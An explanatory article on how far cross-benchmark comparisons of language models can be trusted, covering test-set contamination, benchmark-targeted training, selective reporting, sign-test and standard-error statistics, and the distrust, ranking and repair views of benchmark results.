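# Comparing a model across 47 datasets: how many of the results can be trusted

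## What a comparison across 47 datasets reports and how it can mislead

A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually announce a new model with a table that has a row for each dataset, a column for each model and a percentage in every cell. They have many datasets to choose from. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025.

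Suppose the developer of model A tests it against model B on 47 datasets. A scores higher on 31 of them and B on the other 16, and the developer announces that A is the better model. This example is invented, but claims like it are common. A reader can't tell from the tally alone whether A is better, or whether it got lucky, was trained on the test questions, or has a developer who left out datasets where A did badly.

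### What the percentages measure

Test items vary a good deal. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems. In one, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model must work out the total, which is three bolts. The scoring program checks only the final number. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions on elementary science, such as whether fog is most likely around a marsh, a tundra, the plains or a desert. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, such as writing a function that calculates how many mangoes are in a basket, given the total number of fruit and the number of apples and oranges. The scoring program runs the model's code to check its results.

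Many datasets are divided into a training split, which any model may be trained on, and a test split (or test set), which should stay unseen until evaluation. The score is usually the share of test items the model gets right.

A score also depends on the harness, the software and settings used to test the model. The harness sets the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples before the question, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and how a program extracts the final answer from a long response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, warns that changing a question's layout can substantially change a model's responses, and that many models favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice tests.

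Readers care about a score of 430 out of 500 because they take it as a sign of an ability, such as reasoning or coding, that they can't observe directly. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter shows how this inference can fail, using an imaginary coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming-tutorial site. Its scores barely change from run to run, and the ranking is stable. But the top models are exactly those that trained on the tutorial site, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions rather than coding ability. Testing on more items from the same site would make the scores more precise without fixing this problem.

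### How test items get into the training data

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Post-training then uses much less data, chosen more selectively, to turn the resulting base model into a useful assistant. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything it trained on. Post-training used about 2 million prompts with example responses to imitate, 260,000 pairs of responses in which one is better than the other, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Together these take up less than five gigabytes, under a thousandth of the terabytes of text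 used in pre-training.

Contamination means that a dataset's test items, or close versions of them, are in a model's training data. They can enter at either stage of training. For example, a web page containing a GSM8K test question may be included in the pre-training text. A test item that was in the training data is called a leaked item.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, begin their list of routes into training data with copied repositories. Benchmark developers normally put their files online so that others can run the test. Other people copy the files into their own projects, and programs that collect training data pick up the copies. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found signs of something like this. They gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let each model keep writing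 after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, solved task 66 of HumanEval and then wrote out tasks 67 to 70 in order, each with the benchmark's own reference solution and none of it in the prompt. It also reproduced a typo ("examble") from the original file. Over the whole experiment, the model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval in full. The most likely source is a copy of the entire file, because a blog post about one puzzle wouldn't show the order of the tasks.

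Web pages that quote benchmark items are a patchier source. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces example items from seven benchmarks to the web pages they came from. Its *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* looks for the exact wording of benchmark items in large text collections, including web snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. The monitor found 0.7% of GSM8K items in one 2025 snapshot, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The share for MGSM, a multilingual test built from GSM8K problems, rose from 0.8% to 72.8% between the same two snapshots, which suggests that a few pages quoted much of the test and then dropped out of the crawl. Two developers who gather their data a few weeks apart could have very different exposure to the same dataset.

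The monitor found no more than 0.6% of HumanEval in any of the six 2025 snapshots, so ordinary web pages are unlikely to explain how a model can recite nearly all of it. This isn't conclusive, because code in crawled pages is often mangled and an exact search would miss those copies. A match in a snapshot also doesn't prove much about any particular model, because developers filter web text before they train on it.

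Public training collections can also contain test splits. The Olmo team reported a score for Olmo 3 on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in the model's public reinforcement-learning data. The score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they think the leaked puzzles are the likely reason. The Olmo team has since fixed the error, but anyone who had already downloaded the collection to train another model also got the puzzles, probably without knowing.

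Test questions can also get into training data less visibly through synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If that model starts from a test question, it produces a new question with the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on purpose for their experiments by having Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrase each task in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, five times. They also had it write alternative solutions, which they checked against the original tests. A company that rewrites its training text on a large scale can do the same by accident if the source text contains a test question.

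Soft contamination is training text that has the same meaning as a test item but different wording. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo 3 data contain a differently written function that does the same thing. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such match for every MBPP problem they checked and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. None of the standard filters they tried, including GPT-3's overlap check, removed more than 6.5% of the matches. However, they define a match broadly, to include training examples that pose a more general task than the test item or supply the key idea for solving it. Programmers were also flattening nested lists long before MBPP existed, so a match doesn't mean that anyone copied the test.

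Finally, a developer can deliberately include test items in the training data to raise a score. Reddy M and Karmakar list this too, but outsiders can rarely prove it. ERNIE's recitation is strong evidence that HumanEval was in its training data, but the developer could have added it to cheat or scraped it carelessly.

### How many datasets are exposed, and what that does to a ranking

Most of these routes require the test items to be public, as most are. From the 190 benchmarks in developers' reports, Akhtar and colleagues kept those that tested only text, appeared in at least five reports, and had clear scoring rules and up-to-date results. They added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. Of the 60 benchmarks on their published list, 56 are public and 4 are private. The requirement for public documentation and a current leaderboard probably favours public tests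 over private ones. If the 47 datasets in the invented comparison had the same mix, about 44 would be public.

Public doesn't mean leaked. Qin and colleagues tested for 20 benchmarks and found no complete items from HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500 in the output of any of their four models, although all three are on the public web. (They point out that a zero means only that their probe found nothing.) What matters for a comparison is whether exposure differs between the models, and here it differed enormously. They recalculated each model's average with every leaked item marked wrong:

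| Base model | Average as scored | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the correction, ERNIE drops from first to last, and MiMo falls behind the two models it had beaten. The correction is harsh because ERNIE would surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. Its corrected score of 68.55 therefore underestimates its ability on these tests, and the true order of the four models is still unknown. But ERNIE's original five-point lead is not good evidence that it is the best of the four, because leaked items contributed 16.6 points to its score.

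### Training for the test and choosing what to show

A developer can use benchmark-targeted training to raise a model's score on a dataset without using its test items. The developer trains the model for the dataset's format or type of task, for instance by writing thousands of new word problems in the style of GSM8K and training the model on them. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from "benchleaking", where the test items themselves enter training.

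It's less clear that the practice is wrong. If it makes the model better at arithmetic in general, the higher score reflects a real improvement. If the gain disappears when someone rewrites the questions, part of the score is inflation, meaning that it comes from exposure or selection and not from the ability the test is meant to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously the objection that a developer might reasonably try to cover every common task in training, and that the model could then be useful even if it generalised poorly to new kinds of problem. They reply that the developer should then say so, because people reading a test score usually assume that training and test are separate.

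Selective reporting means publishing only some of the datasets, settings, model versions or runs that were tried. If A's developer had tested both models on 60 datasets and dropped 13 on which B won, the full tally would be 31 to 29, and the developer would not have announced that result.

Gaps in real tables are harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) tried to compare Indian models with the leading international ones, but found that the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models had reported no scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. The Indian models do best on these two tests. Developers may have left out MMLU because several frontier models already score above 90 on it, so it no longer separates them. They might also omit a dataset because of cost or for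 marketing reasons, and readers can't tell the reason from a blank cell.

### Could 31 wins to 16 be luck?

Even with clean data and a complete table, two equally good models won't split 47 datasets evenly. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference between the models.

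The sign test is the simplest way to calculate it for a tally. It ignores the size of each gap and records only which model was ahead, leaving out ties. Assume that A and B are equally good, so that each dataset is like the toss of a fair coin, and that the tosses are independent of one another. There are then $2^{47}$ possible sequences of winners, about 140.7 trillion, all equally likely. In about 2.81 trillion of them A wins 31 times or more, which is 2.0% of the total. B could just as easily have come out ahead by the same margin, so a two-sided test doubles the figure:

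$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{47}} \sum_{k=31}^{47} \binom{47}{k} \approx 0.040$$

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so A's developer can say that the overall lead is significant, though it barely meets that threshold. If B had won just one of the datasets that A won, the tally would be 30 to 17 and p would be 0.079. If a reader excludes one of A's wins because its test items had leaked, the tally is 30 to 16 and p is 0.054.

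The p-value of 0.040 is the probability of a tally at least this lopsided if the two models were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. It doesn't measure how much better A is, because a win by a tenth of a point counts the same as a win by twenty points. It also accounts only for luck, so p would still be 0.040 if A had been trained on the test items of all 31 datasets that it won.

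A related problem, called multiple comparisons, arises when the developer tests every row separately, because each test has its own chance of a false finding. If A and B were equally good and the developer tested each of the 47 rows at the 5% level, about two rows would show a "significant" difference on average. A developer who advertised only those two would seem to have found a real difference. Statisticians have methods to correct for this.

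### What to ask of a single row

The same three questions apply to every row of such a table:

- Was the dataset clean?
- Was the result chosen?
- Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose that on one dataset, model A answers 430 of 500 items correctly (86%) and model B answers 420 (84%). To judge whether either model saw these items in training, a reader needs to know when the items became public, whether anyone searched both models' training data for them, and whether that search would have caught paraphrases. The developer may also have chosen more than the dataset, for example by trying several prompts or versions of A and keeping the best, while running B once on default settings.

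Chance is the easiest of the three to check from the table itself. For a test with $n$ items, on which the models score $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A(1-s_A)}{n} + \frac{s_B(1-s_B)}{n}}$$

Akhtar and colleagues use a version of this formula to decide whether a benchmark can still separate the best models. They replace $n$ with its square root so that a few huge datasets don't dominate their index. That makes sense for ranking benchmarks but would greatly exaggerate the noise in a single row. With $n$ itself, which is 500 here, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, and a gap has to exceed 1.96 times that, or 4.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level. Because both models answer the same questions, an item-by-item comparison could often detect a somewhat smaller gap, but published tables seldom include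 the results for each question. On the scores alone, A's two-point lead could easily be due to chance, yet it counts as one of the 31 wins.

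## Three answers to how far such comparisons can be trusted

Researchers agree that leaked test questions, training aimed at the tests, selective reporting and luck distort benchmark results, but they disagree about how far the results can still be trusted. On the distrust view, scores on fixed public tests no longer count as evidence of ability. On the ranking view, the scores are too high but the models are still mostly in the right order. On the repair view, comparisons can be trustworthy if developers disclose enough and use proper statistics.

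### The parts of a score

Write the score of model $i$ on one dataset as

$$s_i = q_i + e_i + c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's ability, expressed as the average score it would get on unseen items of the same kind. The term $e_i$ is inflation from exposure, which includes leaked items, soft contamination and any gain from benchmark-targeted training that disappears on other tests. The term $c_i$ is inflation from selection, which arises when a developer tries several versions, prompts or runs and publishes the best. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, which averages to zero.

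*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar equation but puts all predictable bias into one term. Separating the two kinds of inflation is useful because they need different remedies. A new test removes inflation from exposure, but a developer can still run a model on it ten times and report the best run.

Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model's true score is 78 on a 500-item test, so a single run has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the developer tests five equally able versions and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would usually be smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in arenas, which rank models by asking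 users to choose between pairs of answers. A developer can enter several near-identical variants of one model and improve its top rank through luck.

For a comparison, what matters is the difference between two scores:

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B) + (c_A - c_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

Any inflation that the two models share drops out. Take the row in which A scored 86% and B scored 84%, and leave selection and noise aside. At least two histories fit those scores:

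| | Model | True score | Inflation from exposure | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | A | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Equal exposure | B | 78 | 6 | 84 |
| Unequal exposure | A | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| Unequal exposure | B | 80 | 4 | 84 |

A is the better model if exposure is equal, but the same reported scores are consistent with B being better if exposure is unequal. The reported order reverses the true one whenever the weaker model's extra inflation exceeds the true gap, which is only two points here.

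A leaked item raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, so the share of leaked items can't simply be added to the true score. If a random share $p$ of the items leaked, and a model with a true score of $q$ percent answers all of those correctly, its expected score is $100p + (1-p)q$. When 30% of the items leak to both models, true scores of 80 and 78 become 86 and 84.6. The stronger model still leads, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, which makes it harder to tell apart from noise. When items leak only to the weaker model, it overtakes the stronger one once $78 + 22p$ exceeds 80. This happens when more than one item in eleven leaks, or at least 46 items out of 500.

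### The distrust view: stop relying on public fixed tests

The case for distrust is that exposure inflates scores by large amounts that differ between models and can't be measured from outside. If so, nobody can subtract $e_A - e_B$ from a published gap, and the true gap could have either sign.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the most sweeping version of this case. They concede that many high scores may be free of contamination, but argue that outsiders can rarely rule it out, which weakens any inference from a score to an ability. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. They also note that OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation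 that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's evidence is weaker than it looks. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a test built partly from private code, at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder by design, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so the difference doesn't measure how inflated the Verified scores are. They also use their doubts about test scores to defend a much larger thesis, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Those doubts can't support it, because a model's ability could be higher or lower than an uninformative score suggests.

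In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly that any test published as plain text can be scraped. A developer who filters out known benchmarks can still take in their items through derivative datasets or distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They point out that GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated, though that figure measures how many items overlapped, not how much scores rose.

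The evidence that exposure differs between models is stronger. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, leaked items contributed up to 16.6 points to ERNIE's average and at most 1.3 to Hy3-preview's. That difference is many times larger than the gaps developers usually base their claims on.

#### What distrust means for the 31 wins

If the distrust view is right, the tally of 31 to 16 is not evidence that A is better, and it wouldn't help anyone forecast the result on 47 new, secret datasets. About 44 of the original 47 datasets would be public, leaving three that a reader could use. Even if A won all three, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

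A list of 47 datasets is hard to rig if a developer would have to train on many of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each model on a real leaderboard, the smallest number of datasets that its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, so training a model on a dataset is like bribing a voter. They assume that this training puts the model first on that dataset and does not change the results on other datasets.

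The answer depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines the results. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning tasks with scores for 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores. It needed 22 under mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks. On the knowledge test MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the median model needed 16 subjects under averaging and 44.5 under mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They note that this is a worst-case result and that a developer may easily find a good strategy on a particular leaderboard.

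Mean win rate gives no such protection in the comparison of A and B. With only two models, a model's win rate is the share of datasets on which it beats the other, so the model that leads on more datasets ranks higher. Suppose A led on 23 datasets and trailed on 24 without having trained on any of them. Its developer could change the result to 31 to 16 by training A on eight of the datasets where it trailed.

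#### What would replace public tests

Supporters of AI competitions call them the gold standard for testing generative models. In classical machine learning, researchers control all of a model's training data, so they know it has never seen the test split. Nobody can guarantee this for a model trained on the web and tested on a public dataset. Competition organisers can restore the guarantee by keeping new test data secret, collecting every entry before a deadline and then scoring all the entries on the same items. No entrant can have trained on the items or had more time with them than another, so $e_A$ and $e_B$ should both be close to zero.

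Competitions can still inflate scores, because entrants often submit many times and see a score after each attempt. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that entrants can then overfit the hidden data by keeping whichever changes happened to raise the score. The competition therefore removes inflation from exposure but introduces inflation from selection. Blum and Hardt propose an algorithm that reports a new score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so that teams cannot learn from small lucky gains. They prove that the resulting leaderboard stays accurate even when each entry depends on earlier feedback, and they tested the algorithm on real entries from the competition site Kaggle. This is a good answer for a single competition, but someone would have to organise a great many to match the breadth of 47 datasets.

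Al-Lawati and colleagues would keep tests public but publish them in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Training a language model requires the whole text of a question, but a model can produce an answer from only certain numbers that it calculated while reading the question. The benchmark's creators would therefore run the questions through a reference model and release those numbers with the correct answers, and evaluators would translate the numbers for use in other models. The translation is the difficult part, because it assumes that different models represent text in similar enough ways, and any error in it would be a new source of unequal scores.

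The main drawback of giving up public tests is that outsiders can no longer check results. Al-Lawati and colleagues raise this problem with private test sets, and add that constantly renewed tests make it hard to compare models over time. Renewal also may not work indefinitely. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's research group describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers keep adding items that current models fail. Esposito and Zhang share many of the worries about contamination but say that benchmark scores aren't useless. In their model, a test gradually loses information as its items become too easy or too well known.

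A defender of distrust can reply that leftover information doesn't help a reader who doesn't know how much is left. This is convincing for a row with a gap of two points, which 46 leaked items could reverse, but much less convincing when the gap is 20 points. By the same arithmetic, more than half the test would have to be leaked for a model with a true score of 60 to overtake a clean model at 80. The case for distrust is therefore strongest for closely matched models, which are also the ones developers most want to compare.

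### The ranking view: scores are inflated but the order mostly holds

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has done most to develop the ranking view. He sets out its historical basis in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For a decade, researchers competed on public image-recognition datasets and broke the textbook rule that test data should stay locked away. Although in theory this should have made the results unreliable, models that did better on ImageNet, the main dataset of the period, also did better on other image datasets, and their order stayed much the same on a re-creation of ImageNet's test set. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the well-known models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy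 figures, however, did not carry over from one dataset to another. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The simplest way to extend this to language models, which goes further than Hardt does, is to treat exposure as largely shared. Developers scrape the same web, which contains the same popular tests, so $e_A$ and $e_B$ should be similar and mostly cancel. In the same essay, Hardt warns that language models differ in how well their training prepared them for a test, and that a worse model may simply have been better prepared. His group argues that evaluators can recover a trustworthy ranking by giving all the models the same preparation.

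#### "Training on the Test Task"

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) report the main experiment in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of using its items. This includes benchmark-targeted training and less deliberate practices, such as choosing a pre-training data mix because it gives good benchmark results.

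They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so they fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guesses. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

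They then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards $\theta$ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test.

To check that the method works as intended, they took only the older models and trained copies of them on the task data. The trained copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models. The lead vanished when they then gave all the models further training of the same kind.

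A further experiment suggests that the lead on MMLU came mostly from skill with the test's format. Researchers usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when scored that way, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when they stopped using lettered options. Memory of particular questions wouldn't explain why the lead depended on the format.

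These results count against the idea that exposure cancels out when models are compared. After equal training, the models' ranks on GSM8K changed by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one model moved 21 places. On MMLU, the average change was 4.8 places and the largest was 16. A reader who had trusted the original order would have made many mistakes about how the models compare.

The adjustment may also remove real differences in ability along with the inflation. If training on 600,000 mathematics problems makes a model better at mathematics, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was partly real, and the extra training let the older models catch up. The experiment with lettered options makes the format explanation convincing for MMLU, but GSM8K has no equivalent experiment.

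#### Whether equal preparation gives a stable order

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 datasets. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset's training split before testing it on that dataset, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how closely the datasets agreed on the ranking of models with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two datasets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two datasets agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of datasets.

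This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about two closely matched models. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank a very large model above a very small one. With a tally of 31 to 16, two datasets picked at random agree on which of A and B is better only 54% of the time, so A and B are much harder to rank than the typical pair in this experiment.

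Hardt's group also has a theoretical argument. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models benchmarking as a game in which each developer has a model whose quality is hidden and can spend money to inflate its score. The paper proves that the usual way of testing has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer would gain by changing only its own spending. Roughly, a developer who is just behind can always spend a bit more to get ahead, so the spending never settles. If the evaluator instead tunes every model before the test, under mild conditions there is a single equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their hidden quality. According to the paper's lay summary, equal tuning reduces what a developer can gain from extra preparation.

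For the 47 datasets, the simple version of the ranking view implies that most of the scores are too high but that A is still the better model. Hardt's version implies that an evaluator could test A's lead by giving A and B the same training for each dataset and running the comparison again. If A is better, it should keep its majority and probably extend it, because equal preparation makes datasets agree more. If A's lead came from preparation, it should shrink or reverse.

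#### Why equal preparation is hard to achieve

Developers can decide how closely to match their training data to a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a program to predict these scores, and uses that program to filter the whole collection. If A's developer does this and B's doesn't, the two models can have very different exposure to material like the test, even if both developers start from the same web data.

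The choice of extra training data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Choosing the training data therefore gives an evaluator another way to influence which model ranks first.

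Wang and Heckel's answer is to do without a training collection. They first use reinforcement learning on a single solved example to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for giving its most frequent answer to each question. Choosing a different example changed the result by less than 1%. To check whether practising on the test questions gave the models an unfair advantage, they also split the test in half, let the models practise on one half and tested them on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

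With this method, the average lead of several fine-tuned models over the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 27% to almost nothing. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent advantage. This supports the ranking view, because a method that removed all differences between models would have removed that advantage too.

Training both models on the same task is a better remedy for benchmark-targeted training than for leaked test items, because it can't give B the answers that A has memorised. The evaluator also needs to be able to train both models, and outsiders often can't train a company's closed model. Many datasets also lack suitable training data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt required at least 1,000 training examples, and only 37 benchmarks in the large evaluation package they started from had that many.

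How models should be ranked also depends on what the ranking is for. A model that does well only after extra training has "potential", but someone who wants to use a model as it comes will care about how well it does without that training. For that person, model A could be the better choice even if model B is better to adapt.

### The repair view: disclose more and analyse it properly

According to the repair view, comparing two models on 47 datasets is a sound method, and the failures come from what developers leave out and how they analyse the rest. Both problems have known remedies. Developers can search their training data for test items, list every dataset and setting they tried, release the results for each question and correct the statistics for the number of comparisons.

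*Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for disclosure: developers should report how far a model's training data overlap with a test. Most publish no such figures, and outsiders can't measure the overlap directly because they don't have the data. The paper accepts the distrust view's premise that outsiders can't measure exposure, but concludes that developers should share what they know.

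Some teams already check their training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes how a team compared 1,535 training tasks, for agents that work through a computer's command line, with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. Using the full instructions of each task, the team looked for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The search for tasks with the same meaning could catch soft contamination, which simpler filters miss. But checking 1,535 tasks is far easier than checking the trillions of words in a pre-training collection, which can also contain leaked items.

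Registration deals with selective reporting. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of how to reward learning agents, fixed its comparisons in advance, along with a rule that a gap had to be at least 0.05 to count as meaningful. It also used Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard for each result when there are several. In one group of six comparisons, the study's reward method succeeded in four and failed in two. In one failure, the rival method did slightly better. In the other, the gap was 0.055, which was large enough for the rule, but the corrected p-value was 0.383. A developer who was free to choose what to report after seeing the results could have shown the gap and left out the p-value.

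If the repair view is right, the tally of 31 to 16 is an unfinished result. If A's developer had registered the 47 datasets, tested both models in the same way and found no overlap with any of the tests, the p-value of 0.040 would be valid and A would have a modest claim to be better overall. That claim would be fragile, since losing a single win to leakage would raise the p-value above 0.05.

Information about overlap can also justify keeping a row that someone who holds the distrust view would discard. Suppose A's developer finds that 25 of the 500 items in the row with scores of 86% and 84% were in A's training data. A answered all 25 correctly, and B answered 21 of them correctly. On the other 475 items, A answered 405 correctly (85.3%) and B answered 399 (84.0%). A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.3, but the comparison is still usable if the search found all the leaked items and the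 remaining items are similar in difficulty to the leaked ones.

#### Whether anyone can rely on the disclosure

The figures on overlap between test items and training data would come from the company with the most to gain from the result. A developer whose model was trained on many test items has the least reason to look for them, and readers can't check a report of "no overlap found" without access to the training data.

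Better statistics can't make up for missing disclosure. If the gap between A and B has a standard error of 2.3 points on each dataset and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average gap over 47 datasets is about 0.34. But if unequal exposure adds one point to A's lead on every dataset, averaging doesn't remove that point. Two equally good models would then appear to differ by about three standard errors, which would look highly significant, and adding more datasets would make the false conclusion look more certain.

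Supporters of repair can answer that developers needn't be the only ones involved. Esposito and Zhang recommend independent governance of the tests, with procedures that everyone can inspect and a protected pool of items that the organisers keep renewing. They argue that being open about procedures makes a test more valid, but that publishing the items makes it less valid because they can then leak. Their economic model suggests why this won't happen without outside money. Whoever pays for a good test receives only part of its value to society, so private companies will spend too little on it.

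This reply brings the repair view closer to the distrust view, since supporters of both want secret test items and independent organisers. They still disagree about existing results. A supporter of repair would ask the developer for the missing information about the 47 datasets, while a supporter of distrust would run a new test.

### The facts on which the views disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments and calculations can address:

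- The distrust view needs leaked items to raise scores by several points in realistic training, while the repair view can survive large effects if developers can find the items and remove them.
- The ranking view needs models to keep roughly the same order on fresh copies of a test, even if all their scores fall.
- The distrust view depends on outsiders being unable to tell which datasets leaked to which model.
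- The repair view assumes that inflation from selection is small, or easy to correct, once developers report everything they tried.
- Both the ranking view and the repair view need a lead of 31 to 16 to be more than luck after allowing for the number of comparisons.
- All calculations based on 47 datasets assume that they are 47 separate and sound measurements, and the case for A weakens if many of them test the same thing or contain faulty items.

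## What planted test items do to a score

Researchers can measure how much leaked test questions raise a score by planting some in a model's training data. They then compare the model's answers with those of a model trained without them, or with its own answers to questions they held back. Magar and Schwartz did this in 2022 with models of 100 to 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and small sentence-classification datasets. Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to MMLU and other tests in 2024. Newer experiments use models with up to 8 billion parameters, still far fewer than the leading models have.

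### How much a leaked item adds

The cleanest figures come from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In each pair, one model's training data included test items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and other datasets, and the other's did not. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the most repeated items weren't systematically easier or harder.

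In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens to estimate the error in a whole test score. They simulated 500-item tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. On MMLU, the typical error was 1.8 points when each leaked item had appeared once in the training data, 6.4 points with 16 copies and 13.1 points with 64 or more.

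The formula for leaked items in the previous section assumed that a model answers all of them correctly. More generally, suppose that a share $p$ of the items leaks to a model with a true score of $q$ percent, and that the leak corrects a share $m$ of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong. The inflation is then

$$e = p \, m \, (100 - q)$$

The clean 8-billion-parameter model scores about 54% on MMLU, so memorizing 30% of the items perfectly would add 13.8 points. The measured errors therefore correspond to an $m$ of about 0.95 with 64 or more copies and 0.46 with 16. With one copy, $m$ is at most 0.13, and part of that is ordinary variation between two training runs.

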